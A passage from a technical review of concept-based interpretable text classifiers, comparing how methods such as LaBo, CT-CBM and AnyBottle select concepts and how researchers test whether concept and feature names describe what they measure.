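Here m is the number of concepts and k is the number of yes/no answers needed to tell the classes apart, which is 4 for ten classes. A classifier with 90% accuracy scores 0.90 with 4 concepts, 0.68 with 64 and 0.64 with 256. The researchers chose the exponent of 0.25, which penalizes long lists lightly. Going from 64 concepts to 256 lowers the score by only about 7%, though there is four times as much to read. The formula also counts two near-duplicates the same as two different concepts.

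### The evidence on text

There is much less evidence for text. Movva and colleagues used lasso and Benara and colleagues used elastic net, but they mainly compared whole methods, which doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule.

*Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (Chen, Li and He, 2024) applies LaBo's approach to text to explain *continuous prompts*, which are trained vectors placed before a text to steer a language model. These vectors don't correspond to words, so the method replaces them with weighted combinations of concepts. GPT-4o writes the candidate concepts, and a greedy algorithm selects some for each class. With BERT and all the training data, the concept version was 90.7% accurate on SST2 and 88.0% on AG News, compared with 91.0% and 88.2% for the original prompts.

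Those results show that selected concepts can replace the prompts. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with random choice or lasso, so it is unclear whether the selection rule was responsible. Training also adjusts the concepts' vectors after selection, so a vector may no longer match its concept's name.

With BERT, accuracy averaged over several training set sizes peaked at 10 concepts per class. Increasing the number to 20 lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 53.9% on SST2, close to random guessing, and from 77.7% to 59.4% on AG News. In LaBo's image experiments, however, accuracy rose steadily up to 50 concepts per class.

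The coverage formula published by Chen and colleagues adds up a candidate's similarity to every chosen concept, while LaBo's counts only the closest one. In the worked example, the published formula would score the two food concepts at 6.05 and the pair "food quality" and "slow service" at 4.95, so it would prefer the duplicates. The formula may be a misprint, because Chen and colleagues describe the function in the same terms as Yang and colleagues do.

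Their AG News concepts still repeat a template. The top three for world news, sports, business and technology each include one that begins "In-depth analysis of". For a one-line story about the swimmer Michael Phelps winning a gold medal, the "In-depth analysis of" concept was about match statistics and player performances, which the story doesn't analyze. Selecting separately for each class allows this repetition because the coverage term never compares concepts across classes.

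### Where the assumptions fail

LaBo's coverage term treats concepts with similar wording as interchangeable. Opposites often have similar embeddings, so choosing "great service" would largely cover "terrible service", and the list could include praise for the service but no complaints about it. Comparing the concepts by their scores on actual texts would separate them, since few reviews get a yes for both.

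Merging concepts because they behave similarly also has problems, since their behavior depends on the collection. If most reviews that complain about the wait also describe a crowded room, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm could merge the two concepts and keep one name. The classifier could not then represent a long wait in an uncrowded restaurant. A cautious researcher could merge only concepts that are close in both wording and scores, and read the remaining pairs herself.

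Coverage also favors vague concepts. If we add "dining experience" to the worked example, with a discriminativeness of only 0.3, the same as "loud room", but a similarity of 0.6 to each of the other four concepts, it has the highest first gain, 3.70 against 3.65 for "food quality". Its gain is high because it is moderately close to everything. The greedy algorithm picks it first and "food quality" second, and no longer selects "slow service". This is also the best pair under the formula, so a better search wouldn't help.

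The candidate pool can also distort coverage. If a language model wrote "tasty dishes" in twenty different ways, one food concept would gain up to twenty points for covering them all, so the idea with the most rewordings would count as the most important. Removing near-duplicates first, as Wang and Paschke do, reduces this effect.

A researcher could instead count the texts that at least one chosen concept covers, so that each concept adds only the reviews the others miss. This measure also has diminishing returns, so the greedy algorithm still works. It ignores how concepts are worded, but "mentions the food" would still cover nearly every review, so the objective would need a discriminativeness term to keep it off the list.

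Scoring the texts is the main expense, because lasso, merging and text coverage all need a score for every candidate on every text in the sample before the researcher knows which candidates she will keep. This costs little with embeddings, but with a language model it is the expense that Feng and colleagues objected to. Selecting on a few hundred reviews would cost less, but lasso's choice between near-duplicates would then depend even more on chance.

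## Adding concepts until the classifier matches a black-box model

Most of the selection rules in the previous section require the researcher to choose the length of the list. Movva and colleagues asked for 20 concepts, and LaBo uses 50 per class by default. A researcher who doesn't know how many concepts a task requires could instead keep adding them until the classifier does as well as an unrestricted model. This only helps if people can use the resulting list, and researchers disagree about how long such a list should be.

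### Short lists and long lists

The argument for short lists is that people can take in only so many concepts. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), participants compared explanations of an image classifier that used 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts. 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Seeing 16 or 32 concepts instead of 8 also didn't help participants predict the classifier's output. The concepts they selected pointed to the classifier's actual answer 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts, 63.2% with 16 and 63.6% with 32.

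The argument for long concept lists is that short ones leave out things the model uses. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports an experiment that trained concept-based versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on random samples from a list of 4,751 concepts. With 250 concepts, the concept-based version chose the same label as CLIP for 69% of images. Agreement rose to 89% with 1,000 concepts and 93% with the full list. For almost a third of images, the 250-concept version would therefore explain a label that CLIP had not given, though a carefully chosen 250 would probably do better than a random sample.

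On text, longer lists can also make training fail. *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) tried 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts on AG News. Five concepts had the most influence on the predictions, 10 recovered more of the original accuracy, and training broke down with 50 or 100. The paper suggests that the best number usually rises with the number of classes. Other factors must matter too, because Stammer and colleagues, working on images, ended up with 34 concepts for ten easily distinguished kinds of object and 447 for seven kinds of skin lesion.

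The two sides differ partly because the study of participants' preferences concerns the length of a single explanation, while the CLIP experiment concerns the size of the whole vocabulary. A vocabulary of 94 concepts can still produce eight-concept explanations if only a few concepts apply to each text, but someone still has to check all 94 names.

### Completeness as the arbiter

Both sides could accept the shortest list that keeps everything the task needs, which completeness is supposed to identify. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes whether a concept is related to a model's predictions from whether the list as a whole is sufficient to reproduce them. For example, several concepts could each be mildly related to the prediction while the most important one is missing.

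Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned sufficiency into a score:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of guessing)

A list of concepts scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it matches the original model. To find the best accuracy a list can reach, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn the concept scores back into the model's internal vectors, and the model's upper layers predict the label from those vectors.

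They tried this on IMDB film reviews, with a classifier that was 90% accurate. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, equivalent to about 89% accuracy if guessing gives 50%. The concepts were patterns their method had learned from ten-word passages. Two responded to criticism, with "worst" and "awful" among the most frequent words for one, and the other two responded mostly to praise. A reader learns little from them beyond the fact that positive reviews contain praise.

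Completeness can also mislead a procedure that adds one concept at a time. Yeh and colleagues give an abstract example, and sarcasm provides a concrete one. Suppose half of all reviews are sarcastic, and words of praise go with a good rating in sincere reviews and a bad rating in sarcastic ones. Knowing only whether the words are praise, or only whether the review is sarcastic, gives 50% accuracy. Each concept alone therefore has a completeness of 0, although the two together determine the rating. Since neither helps when added alone, the procedure may stop before it has both.

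A long enough list of concepts is complete even if the concepts are meaningless. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that a linear classifier using random, untrained concept scores gets closer to one using the model's full vector as the number of concepts grows, and matches it exactly when there are as many concepts as numbers in the vector. The standard version of BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers, so 768 random concepts would be complete. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated the effect on images of digits. As random concepts were added, accuracy approached the 99% reached by a model that used all the pixels. Completeness is therefore informative only when the list is much shorter than the vector.

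### CT-CBM: stopping when an extra channel no longer helps

Bhan and colleagues built a system, CT-CBM, that adds a concept bottleneck to a text classifier already fine-tuned for a task. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small language model, reads each training text once and lists its main topics. A clustering algorithm groups the topics by meaning, so "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" go in the same group. Gemma then names each group based on the 15 topics closest to its center, and it names this one "supernatural entities". A concept counts as present in a text if one of the text's topics belongs to the group.

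Tagging takes much less computation than C3M, in which a language model judges every text on every concept. For the 4,000 AG News training texts and a list of 41 concepts, C3M needs 164,000 judgments, while CT-CBM needs 4,000 readings.

The system then scores each candidate concept by multiplying its importance by its identifiability. Both depend on the concept's direction, which is the average vector of the texts that have the concept minus the average vector of those that don't. *Importance* measures how strongly this direction lines up with the parts of a text's vector that the classifier relied on for the correct label, averaged over the training texts. *Identifiability* is the F1 score of a simple rule that predicts a text has the concept if it lies further along the direction than the median text.

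The median cutoff disadvantages rare concepts because it marks half of the texts as having the concept, however rare it is. If a concept occurs in 5% of texts, even a perfect ranking gives a precision of 10% and an F1 of 0.18, while a concept that occurs in half of them can reach an F1 of 1. A rare concept such as food poisoning would need more than five times the importance of a common one to get the same score.

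CT-CBM starts with a small set of high-scoring concepts that together cover at least 99% of the training texts. To avoid picking concepts that occur in the same texts, it groups the candidates by how often they occur together and draws from each group in turn. Each later round adds one concept per group.

In every round, Bhan and colleagues train two versions of the classifier. One predicts from the concepts alone, and the other also has an uninterpreted channel, a layer that goes straight from the text's vector to the label and can use anything the concepts miss. When the plain version reaches 95% of the performance of the version with the channel, they stop adding concepts and discard the channel. This is a loose standard, since they can stop with a plain version that is 86.5% accurate if the version with the channel is 91% accurate.

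### What CT-CBM's short lists achieve

The table gives accuracy in percent with BERT as the original classifier. The numbers in parentheses are F1 scores for concept detection, which compare the concepts each model predicted with the concept labels. C3M and CT-CBM were trained on concepts and labels produced by C3M's procedure, with Gemma in place of ChatGPT, while CB-LLM was trained on scores from an embedding model.

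| Dataset | Original classifier | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concepts in C3M and CB-LLM | Concepts in CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 (68.8) | 90.0 (56.0) | 90.6 (74.5) | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 (79.5) | 99.3 (56.0) | 99.5 (92.9) | 63 | 18 |
| Legal contracts | 95.6 | 97.0 (64.7) | 95.1 (47.7) | 96.1 (80.2) | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 (53.5) | 57.9 (29.2) | 56.7 (62.3) | 57 | 15 |
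| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.6 (68.7) | 91.4 (29.8) | 92.7 (84.5) | 68 | 14 |

CT-CBM is about as accurate as its competitors while using at most a third as many concepts. Its lead in concept detection is harder to interpret. CT-CBM selects concepts partly because they are easy to detect, so its average detection score would be higher even if it detected each concept no better than C3M does. CB-LLM produces graded similarities, which Bhan and colleagues had to convert to yes-or-no labels for the comparison. The reference labels also come from Gemma rather than from people.

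CT-CBM's concepts came from C3M's procedure, so these results test how CT-CBM chooses concepts, not the topic tagging. When the tagged topics supplied the concepts, accuracy with BERT held up, but CT-CBM's detection score fell from 74.5 to 52.1 on AG News and from 84.5 to 50.4 on film genres. One likely reason is that Gemma lists only the main topics of a text. A story that mentions money in passing gets no money tag, so a detector that picks up the mention is counted as wrong.

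The importance scores matter little for accuracy. Bhan and colleagues replaced them with random numbers in ten runs. On AG News, the average accuracy was 90.5% with 13.5 concepts, compared with 90.6% with 12 for the full method. On film genres, it was 91.7%, compared with 92.7% for the full method. Detection scores fell on two of the three datasets, for example from 92.9 to 78.6 on DBpedia.

I suspect accuracy holds up because the original classifier is already fine-tuned. Its vectors separate the four topics of AG News before any concepts are added, so a dozen graded scores computed from them can encode the topic whatever the scores are called. CT-CBM also trains the concept scores and the prediction layer together, which fits the scores more closely to the label. If I'm right, matching the original classifier shows that 12 scores are enough for AG News, but not that these 12 concepts are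 the right ones.

The concept names give another reason for doubt. Bhan and colleagues changed "stock" to "man" in a business story, which made the classifier label it as sports. The concepts shifted from "Financial terms related to money" to "Acronyms/initials". Few readers would accept acronyms as a reason for calling a story sports, though sports stories may well contain more of them.

On the medical abstracts, CT-CBM was 6 points less accurate than the original classifier, a larger gap than the 5% the stopping rule allows. The rule compares CT-CBM with and without the channel, so it can miss a shortfall that affects both. More concepts from the same pool probably wouldn't have helped, since C3M used all 57 and had the same accuracy.

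The original classifier can also be too weak to serve as a standard. When Bhan and colleagues started from Gemma-2-2B instead of BERT, CT-CBM was 91.1% accurate on AG News and the original classifier only 85.7%. A concept list that is enough to match such a classifier may still leave out many useful concepts.

### AnyBottle: choosing what the teacher uses and the list lacks

Stammer and colleagues' AnyBottle selects its concepts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, guided by a *teacher*, a black-box classifier whose outputs the concepts should reproduce. For text, the teacher is a small network that takes vectors from Gemma-2-2B as input and is trained on the labels. The pool has 64,512 features from the same language model. A text's score on a feature is the feature's highest activation on any token.

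Each round begins by measuring what the current list fails to explain:

R = Y_T − (C_S W + b)

Y_T holds the teacher's outputs for every text and class, and C_S holds the texts' scores on the concepts selected so far. W and b are the weights and constants that bring the concepts as close as possible to the teacher. The residual, R, is what remains. Each candidate j, with scores c_j, then gets

s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖

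The numerator is large if the teacher's outputs differ from the fit in the same direction across the texts where the candidate is active. Dividing by ‖c_j‖ keeps a candidate from being selected just because its activations are large.

Suppose a teacher gives four reviews positive scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and the only concept so far is "praises the food", which applies to reviews 1 and 2. The best fit predicts 0.7 for those two reviews and 0.3 for the others, leaving residuals of +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2.

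| Candidate | Active on reviews | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complains about the wait | 2 and 4 | 0.28 |
| Describes a loud room | 4 | 0.20 |
| Tasty dishes | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| Mentions the menu | all four | 0 |

"Tasty dishes" scores 0 because it applies to the same reviews as the concept already on the list, so the formula needs no separate penalty for this kind of redundancy. "Mentions the menu" scores 0 because the constant b already accounts for anything true of every review. Adding the wait concept makes the fit exact, so selection can stop.

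AnyBottle calculates this score for at most 30 of the 64,512 features in each round. To narrow them down, it takes the texts with the largest residuals (800 for AG News) and looks for tokens that influenced the teacher but not the current concept classifier. Only features active on those tokens can be candidates. For text, it also drops any feature whose direction is too similar to that of one already selected. On the six image datasets, choosing features at random instead of using these steps increased the average number of concepts from 145 to 231 and the accuracy gap to the teacher from 0.4 to 2.1 points.

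Selection ends when any of these conditions holds:

- No candidate passes the filters, or every score is close to zero (for text, in three rounds running).
- The classifier's accuracy on validation texts is close enough to the teacher's. For text, it has to match.
- Neither accuracy nor the share of the teacher's variance explained has improved for a set number of rounds, which is 30 for text.
- The system reaches a limit on rounds, which is 200 for text.

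Stammer and colleagues then keep the list with the best validation accuracy and train a final prediction layer on the true labels. During training they cut the list off at different lengths, so the classifier can label an easy text from the first few concepts and use more for a hard one.

### AnyBottle's results on text

Stammer and colleagues tested two text datasets, AG News and PubMed-20k. The PubMed-20k task is to decide whether a sentence from a medical abstract gives the background, objective, methods, results or conclusion. The accuracies below are averages over the classes, in percent. The "full pool" classifier is a linear layer on all the features. The autointerpretation score (AIS) measures how well a written description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. The *zero-shot* teacher is a small chat model, Gemma-3-1B, that is prompted to name the class without any training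 on the task.

| Dataset and teacher | Teacher | AnyBottle | AnyBottle concepts | AnyBottle AIS | Full pool | Active features in pool | Full pool AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained | 90.54 | 90.36 | 94 | 0.469 | 90.42 | 31,477 | 0.327 |
| PubMed, trained | 76.05 | 76.03 | 100 | 0.526 | 73.58 | 25,893 | 0.453 |
| AG News, zero-shot | 69.68 | 70.50 | 30 | 0.094 | 88.25 | 9,710 | 0.157 |
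| PubMed, zero-shot | 27.88 | 43.81 | 23 | 0.146 | 70.92 | 7,853 | 0.087 |

With a trained teacher, about a hundred concepts do as well as tens of thousands, and on PubMed they do better. The selected features are also easier to describe than a typical feature from the pool. But the full pool is easy to beat on length because nothing in its training limits how many features it uses, and its count of 31,477 is just the number of features active on at least five test texts. Stammer and colleagues did not compare AnyBottle on text with a lasso on the same features or any other method that produces a short list. They also disclose that AI tools wrote code for both AnyBottle and the rival methods and that they didn't systematically test all of it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

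The lists don't shrink much for easy texts. On AG News, AnyBottle's classifier needed its first 63 concepts to reach about 81% accuracy, which is 90% of its full accuracy. CT-CBM reached 90.6% with 12 concepts, probably because its scores come from a classifier fine-tuned on AG News, while AnyBottle takes its features from an unchanged language model and adapts only the autoencoder. The number of concepts a task needs depends on how much information each score already carries about the label.

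The zero-shot results show that AnyBottle can miss useful features when its teacher is inaccurate. The available features held enough information for 88.25% accuracy on AG News, but AnyBottle selected 30 of them and reached 70.50%. It chose features to reproduce a teacher that was wrong about 30% of the time, so a classifier that matched the teacher would be only about 70% accurate. On PubMed, the teacher was barely better than guessing among five classes. Training the final layer on true labels raised AnyBottle's accuracy to 43.81%, well above the teacher's, but that layer couldn't use features AnyBottle hadn't selected.

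### Copying the teacher's shortcuts

A strong teacher can also introduce spurious concepts. Suppose most training reviews of one restaurant chain are negative, and the teacher has learned to lower the score whenever the chain's name appears. Reviews of the chain will have large residuals until the list includes a concept like "mentions the chain". Adding that concept makes the list more complete, even though the name doesn't describe the food or the service.

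Stammer and colleagues grant this objection. They write that AnyBottle selects a concept for reducing disagreement with the teacher, "not for being correct", and warn against treating a short list as proof that the teacher is free of shortcuts. They reply that a person can read a few dozen concepts and notice a suspicious one, which is hardly possible with thousands.

I find the reply reasonable, but it depends on the suspicious concept having an accurate name. In their image experiments, the naming system called one feature a fuel nozzle, although it was also active on what were probably chainsaw handles. The stopping rule also causes a problem for a reader who spots the shortcut. If she deletes "mentions the chain" and resumes the search, the old residuals return, and the system will tend to pick the closest substitute, such as a feature for the chain's best-known dish. To avoid this, she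 would first have to retrain the teacher without the shortcut.

### Matching a teacher or predicting the label

Whether a copied shortcut is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If a booking site already uses the classifier to rank restaurants, an auditor needs a concept list that includes the chain's name, because the classifier relies on it. Leaving the name out would make the list a less accurate description of the classifier, even if the list then predicted the ratings better. A researcher who wants to know what diners care about doesn't need the chain's name and should select concepts that predict the ratings rather than the classifier's output.

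She may still want a black-box model for comparison. If her concepts predict the right star rating for 60% of reviews, she can't tell whether the list is missing something or the ratings depend on things the reviews don't mention. If a network that uses the full text gets 75%, that suggests the list is missing something, while 61% suggests the ratings depend on things outside the reviews. Yeh and colleagues note that their score can also measure how well concepts explain a dataset independently of any model, but it then doesn't estimate how predictable the labels are.

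A teacher's outputs are also more detailed than labels. A lukewarm review and an ecstatic one may both be labeled "positive", while the teacher might score them 0.55 and 0.99. Selecting concepts to match those scores can add a concept that separates the two reviews.

CT-CBM and AnyBottle both mix two aims, explaining a black-box model and predicting the true labels. In CT-CBM, Bhan and colleagues measure each concept's importance inside the black-box model but train the concept model on the true labels. In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues select concepts to match the black-box model, then train the final layer on the true labels, so that layer's weights may not reflect how the black-box model weighs the concepts. An auditor would want to use the black-box model's outputs for both steps.

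She would also need to know how often the two models agree, which is closer to Kůr and colleagues' stricter definition of completeness. On AG News, the teacher and AnyBottle's classifier are each wrong on just under 10% of stories, so they could disagree on anywhere from almost none to 19%. The CLIP experiment measured agreement directly. With 1,000 concepts, accuracy on the classes used in training was only 1.2 points lower than with the full list, but the concept model gave a different label from CLIP on 11% of images.

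## Whether a concept's name describes what it measures

A concept list can match a black-box model closely and still mislead readers if its names are wrong. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a name needs, and many accept a readable name without further evidence. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) noted in *Reading Tea Leaves* that people who use topic models typically assume the topics are meaningful. The case for accepting readable names is that explanations are for people, who can use a name like "slow service" as soon as they read it, and that no short phrase will match every activation of a learned feature.

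Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, want evidence that a concept's name predicts its scores. They warn that an incorrect explanation can be intuitive and appealing, and that the error then spreads to work that relies on it, such as safety assessments.

The dispute is sharpest for learned features, but it also affects lists written in advance, as Ludan and colleagues' "fact checking" concept showed.

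### A name as a prediction

In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI proposed treating a feature's name as a classifier. Someone who knows only the name predicts which texts activate the feature, and the predictions can be too broad or too narrow.

Suppose a feature is active on 40 of 1,000 reviews of shops, hotels and restaurants, and a language model names it "mentions food". The name is true of 100 of the reviews, including 36 of the 40 on which the feature is active.

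recall = 36/40 = 0.90

precision = 36/100 = 0.36

F1 = (2 × 0.90 × 0.36) / (0.90 + 0.36) ≈ 0.51

Recall is high because the name fits nearly every review that activates the feature, but precision is low because the name also fits 64 reviews that don't activate it. A reader who sees a 0 on "mentions food" for one of those 64 reviews will wrongly conclude that the review doesn't mention food.

Comparing the 36 reviews with the 64 would probably show how they differ. If most of the 36 complain that the food was cold, a better name is "complains of cold food". Suppose that name is true of 42 reviews, 35 of which activate the feature.

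| Measure | "Mentions food" | "Complains of cold food" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| F1 on the 40 active reviews and 40 random inactive ones | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The difference between the names is hard to see in the last two rows. For a yes/no name, AUC is the average of the share of active reviews that the name fits and the share of inactive reviews that it rules out. "Mentions food" rules out 896 of the 960 inactive reviews, so its 64 errors have little effect on its AUC. A random sample of 40 inactive reviews would typically include only two or three of those errors.

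Names can also be too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The name "the word 'stop'" is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but misses every "won't stop".

### Describe and simulate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) automates both naming neurons and checking the names, for the 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. A neuron here is a single number inside the network. GPT-4 reads texts along with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of the neuron. It then tries to predict the activation on each token from the description alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

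OpenAI's summary of the work reports that the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. The descriptions were worse than those people wrote. They improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

A broad name can score well because of how researchers choose the test texts. Huang and colleagues note that the score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. They imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is false, but the error shows up only if a random text contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. The test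 would often miss the errors of "mentions food" too, since five random reviews would include none of its 64 false matches about 72% of the time.

In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI credit one author with finding a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that the descriptions were overly broad.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the simulated activations with yes/no judgments in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They argue that a sparse autoencoder's feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a good name should mainly distinguish texts where the feature is active from texts where it is not.

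In *detection*, a language model reads the name and decides which of several texts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the model decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. A name can do well on detection if it identifies the right kind of text but is wrong about which words matter, and on fuzzing if it identifies the right words but ignores the context. For example, if a feature is active on "cold" only in complaints about food, the name "the word 'cold'" could do well on fuzzing but worse on detection, because it also fits a review of a cold hotel room. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

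Detection and fuzzing are appealing partly because they cost less than simulation. Scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs an estimated $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper of two kinds of simulation.

Raters judged 81 names on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation, to show which score agrees best with people. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 and 0.32 for two other automated scores. Even the best score ranks names only roughly as people do. EleutherAI's earlier blog post had also reported that the scoring model in fuzzing failed to recognize wrongly highlighted examples.

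These scores do catch some very broad names. One feature's name covers proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, which is nearly every noun. It scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing, not far above guessing. A name like "mentions food" is harder to catch because most random texts don't mention food.

Paulo and colleagues ran into the same problem that Movva and colleagues had with the Napoleon feature. Names written from only the highest activations missed many texts with weaker ones, while names written from the whole range were sometimes too broad to mean much. Accuracy and readability can therefore conflict. Paulo and colleagues expect shorter names to be more useful, but their scores don't account for length.

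Some features have no suitable name of this kind. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it share no simple pattern. It would make a poor concept for a text classifier, since a reader couldn't tell what in the text it was scoring.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues ran the check that simulation leaves out on a sample of 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which come from the top 0.6% of neurons. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. If the description is right, the neuron should be active on every sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for passages that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covers them.

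Average precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0. One neuron described as responding to color words was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta", and was also active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. However, all 300 descriptions had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The simulation score may still separate bad descriptions from mediocre ones, but it evidently can't distinguish the good ones among those with the highest scores.

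Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons have the effect their descriptions suggest. A model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should continue with 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving them the activations they have when the prompt contains 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, swapping the activations of neurons that GPT-4 had described as relevant worked no better than swapping those of random neurons. Numbers were the only exception. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the target words had much larger effects, so the network encoded the concepts, but GPT-4's descriptions did not reliably identify the neurons that encoded them.

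A concept bottleneck model needs this causal test less because it computes the label from the concept scores by design. The test matters to an auditor who uses feature names to explain a separate black-box model.

The wording of the descriptions was often ambiguous, even before any test. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". One description, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could cover all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may describe neurons better than English. That wouldn't suit a vocabulary for diners or doctors, who need ordinary language, but a codebook entry with explicit exclusions would remove much of the ambiguity.

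### What later tests added

Features from sparse autoencoders are easier to describe than neurons. Paulo and colleagues found that the features' names scored significantly higher than the neurons' names, even when they kept only the most active neurons on each token. However, the tests have the same weaknesses for features as for neurons.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 evaluation methods into one framework and proposes two sanity checks, the missing labels test and the extra labels test. A sound measure should give a lower score when a name's labels omit true cases or include false ones. Several common practices fail, including using recall alone or AUC, and mixing top-activating texts with random ones. The two food names show the problem with AUC, since their AUCs are nearly equal.

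*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) checks a feature's name by generating new texts that should activate the feature and counting how many do. It reports eight features that had autointerpretation scores above 0.9 but did not activate on any of the new texts. The test may be at fault for three of them, because the new texts began with the key words. Some features with low autointerpretation scores responded to at least 80% of the new texts and looked interpretable, so a low score does not prove that a concept is meaningless.

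*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out that many features can share a name. In the collection it studies, the ten most common names cover 38.9% of the named features, and one feature called "plural nouns" shares its name with 100 others. If that feature has a detection score of 0.95, its name predicts when it is active, but the name may predict the other 100 just as well. Detection scoring compares a name only with its own feature, so it can't reveal this overlap. It may even encourage generic names, because a phrase that fits a whole group of features scores well for each.

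A researcher with a short vocabulary can test its names directly. If she has 20 concepts, she can apply every name to a sample of texts and see whether each name matches its own feature better than the other 19.

Some recent work also uses harder negative examples, which are texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. If all 40 inactive reviews in the food example came from the 64 that mention food, the measured precision of "mentions food" would be 36/76, or 0.47, instead of about 0.93. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes up to 50 such texts per feature. It uses two language models from different developers, which write names and test each other's. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent proposes a name, tests it on the feature's real activations and refines it, with up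 to seven measures side by side.

### Asking people

The simplest human test is a rating scale like the one Paulo and colleagues used. But the rater sees the name first and may look for a way to make it fit. CB-LLM's crowdworkers, for example, gave middling ratings even to randomly chosen texts.

Chang and colleagues devised a test with a right answer, called *word intrusion*, for topic models. As Mayhew (2013) describes it in a university presentation of the paper, the researcher takes a topic's five most probable words and adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. The researcher then shuffles the six words and asks a person to spot the intruder. In "soup, pasta, parking, sauce, dessert, menu", most people would pick "parking". If a topic has no common theme, people have to guess and will be right one time in six. The intruder has to be probable in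 another topic because otherwise people could spot it just for being a rare word.

Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model in large user studies. They found that models with higher *held-out likelihood*, the probability a model gives to texts it hasn't seen, may infer less meaningful topics. One plausible reason is that a model can predict words better by tracking many small statistical patterns that people wouldn't recognize as themes. A researcher who chooses a topic model by statistical fit alone could therefore end up with a less readable one.

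Word intrusion shows whether a set of words belongs together, but not whether a given name fits it. The food topic would pass even if someone had named it "complains of cold food". Word intrusion also can't detect that two topics are nearly identical, since both would pass. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), which uses human annotators to evaluate 18 topic models, adds a *word mixing* task to detect such overlap. Annotators see a group of words and say whether it comes from one topic or two, and the task uses the pairs of topics that are easiest to confuse.

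### Training a classifier to have nameable concepts

All of these tests come after the concepts are fixed. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar test during training. Its system, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts along with the labels, without concept annotations. A concept's score for a text is the total of its attention over the text's tokens.

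After an initial round of training, GPT-4o reads the ten texts on which a concept is strongest and either summarizes the pattern in at most ten words or reports that there is none. GPT-4o-mini then gets the summary and highlights the related tokens in further texts. Training continues with an added penalty for each concept:

penalty = importance × average of ‖A − S‖²

A is the concept's attention on each token, S is the highlighting, and importance measures how much the concept affects the predictions. If GPT-4o found no pattern, S is 0 everywhere, so training weakens the concept. The cycle repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

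Unlike other methods, which rename a concept to fit its scores, ECO-Concept changes the scores. If GPT-4o had called the cold food concept "mentions food", the highlights would cover every mention of food, and training would push the concept to respond to all of them. The name would become more accurate, but the classifier could lose the narrower concept, which may be more useful.

ECO-Concept was as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets. On AG News, for example, both scored 94.1%. In the human study, participants saw four texts with highlighted passages and had to find the one that didn't share the concept, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. ECO-Concept had the best results on every dataset. Participants found the right text 90.0% of the time on AG News, compared with 76.7% for the next best method, but on a dataset of scientific citations the figures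 were 70.0% and 68.3%.

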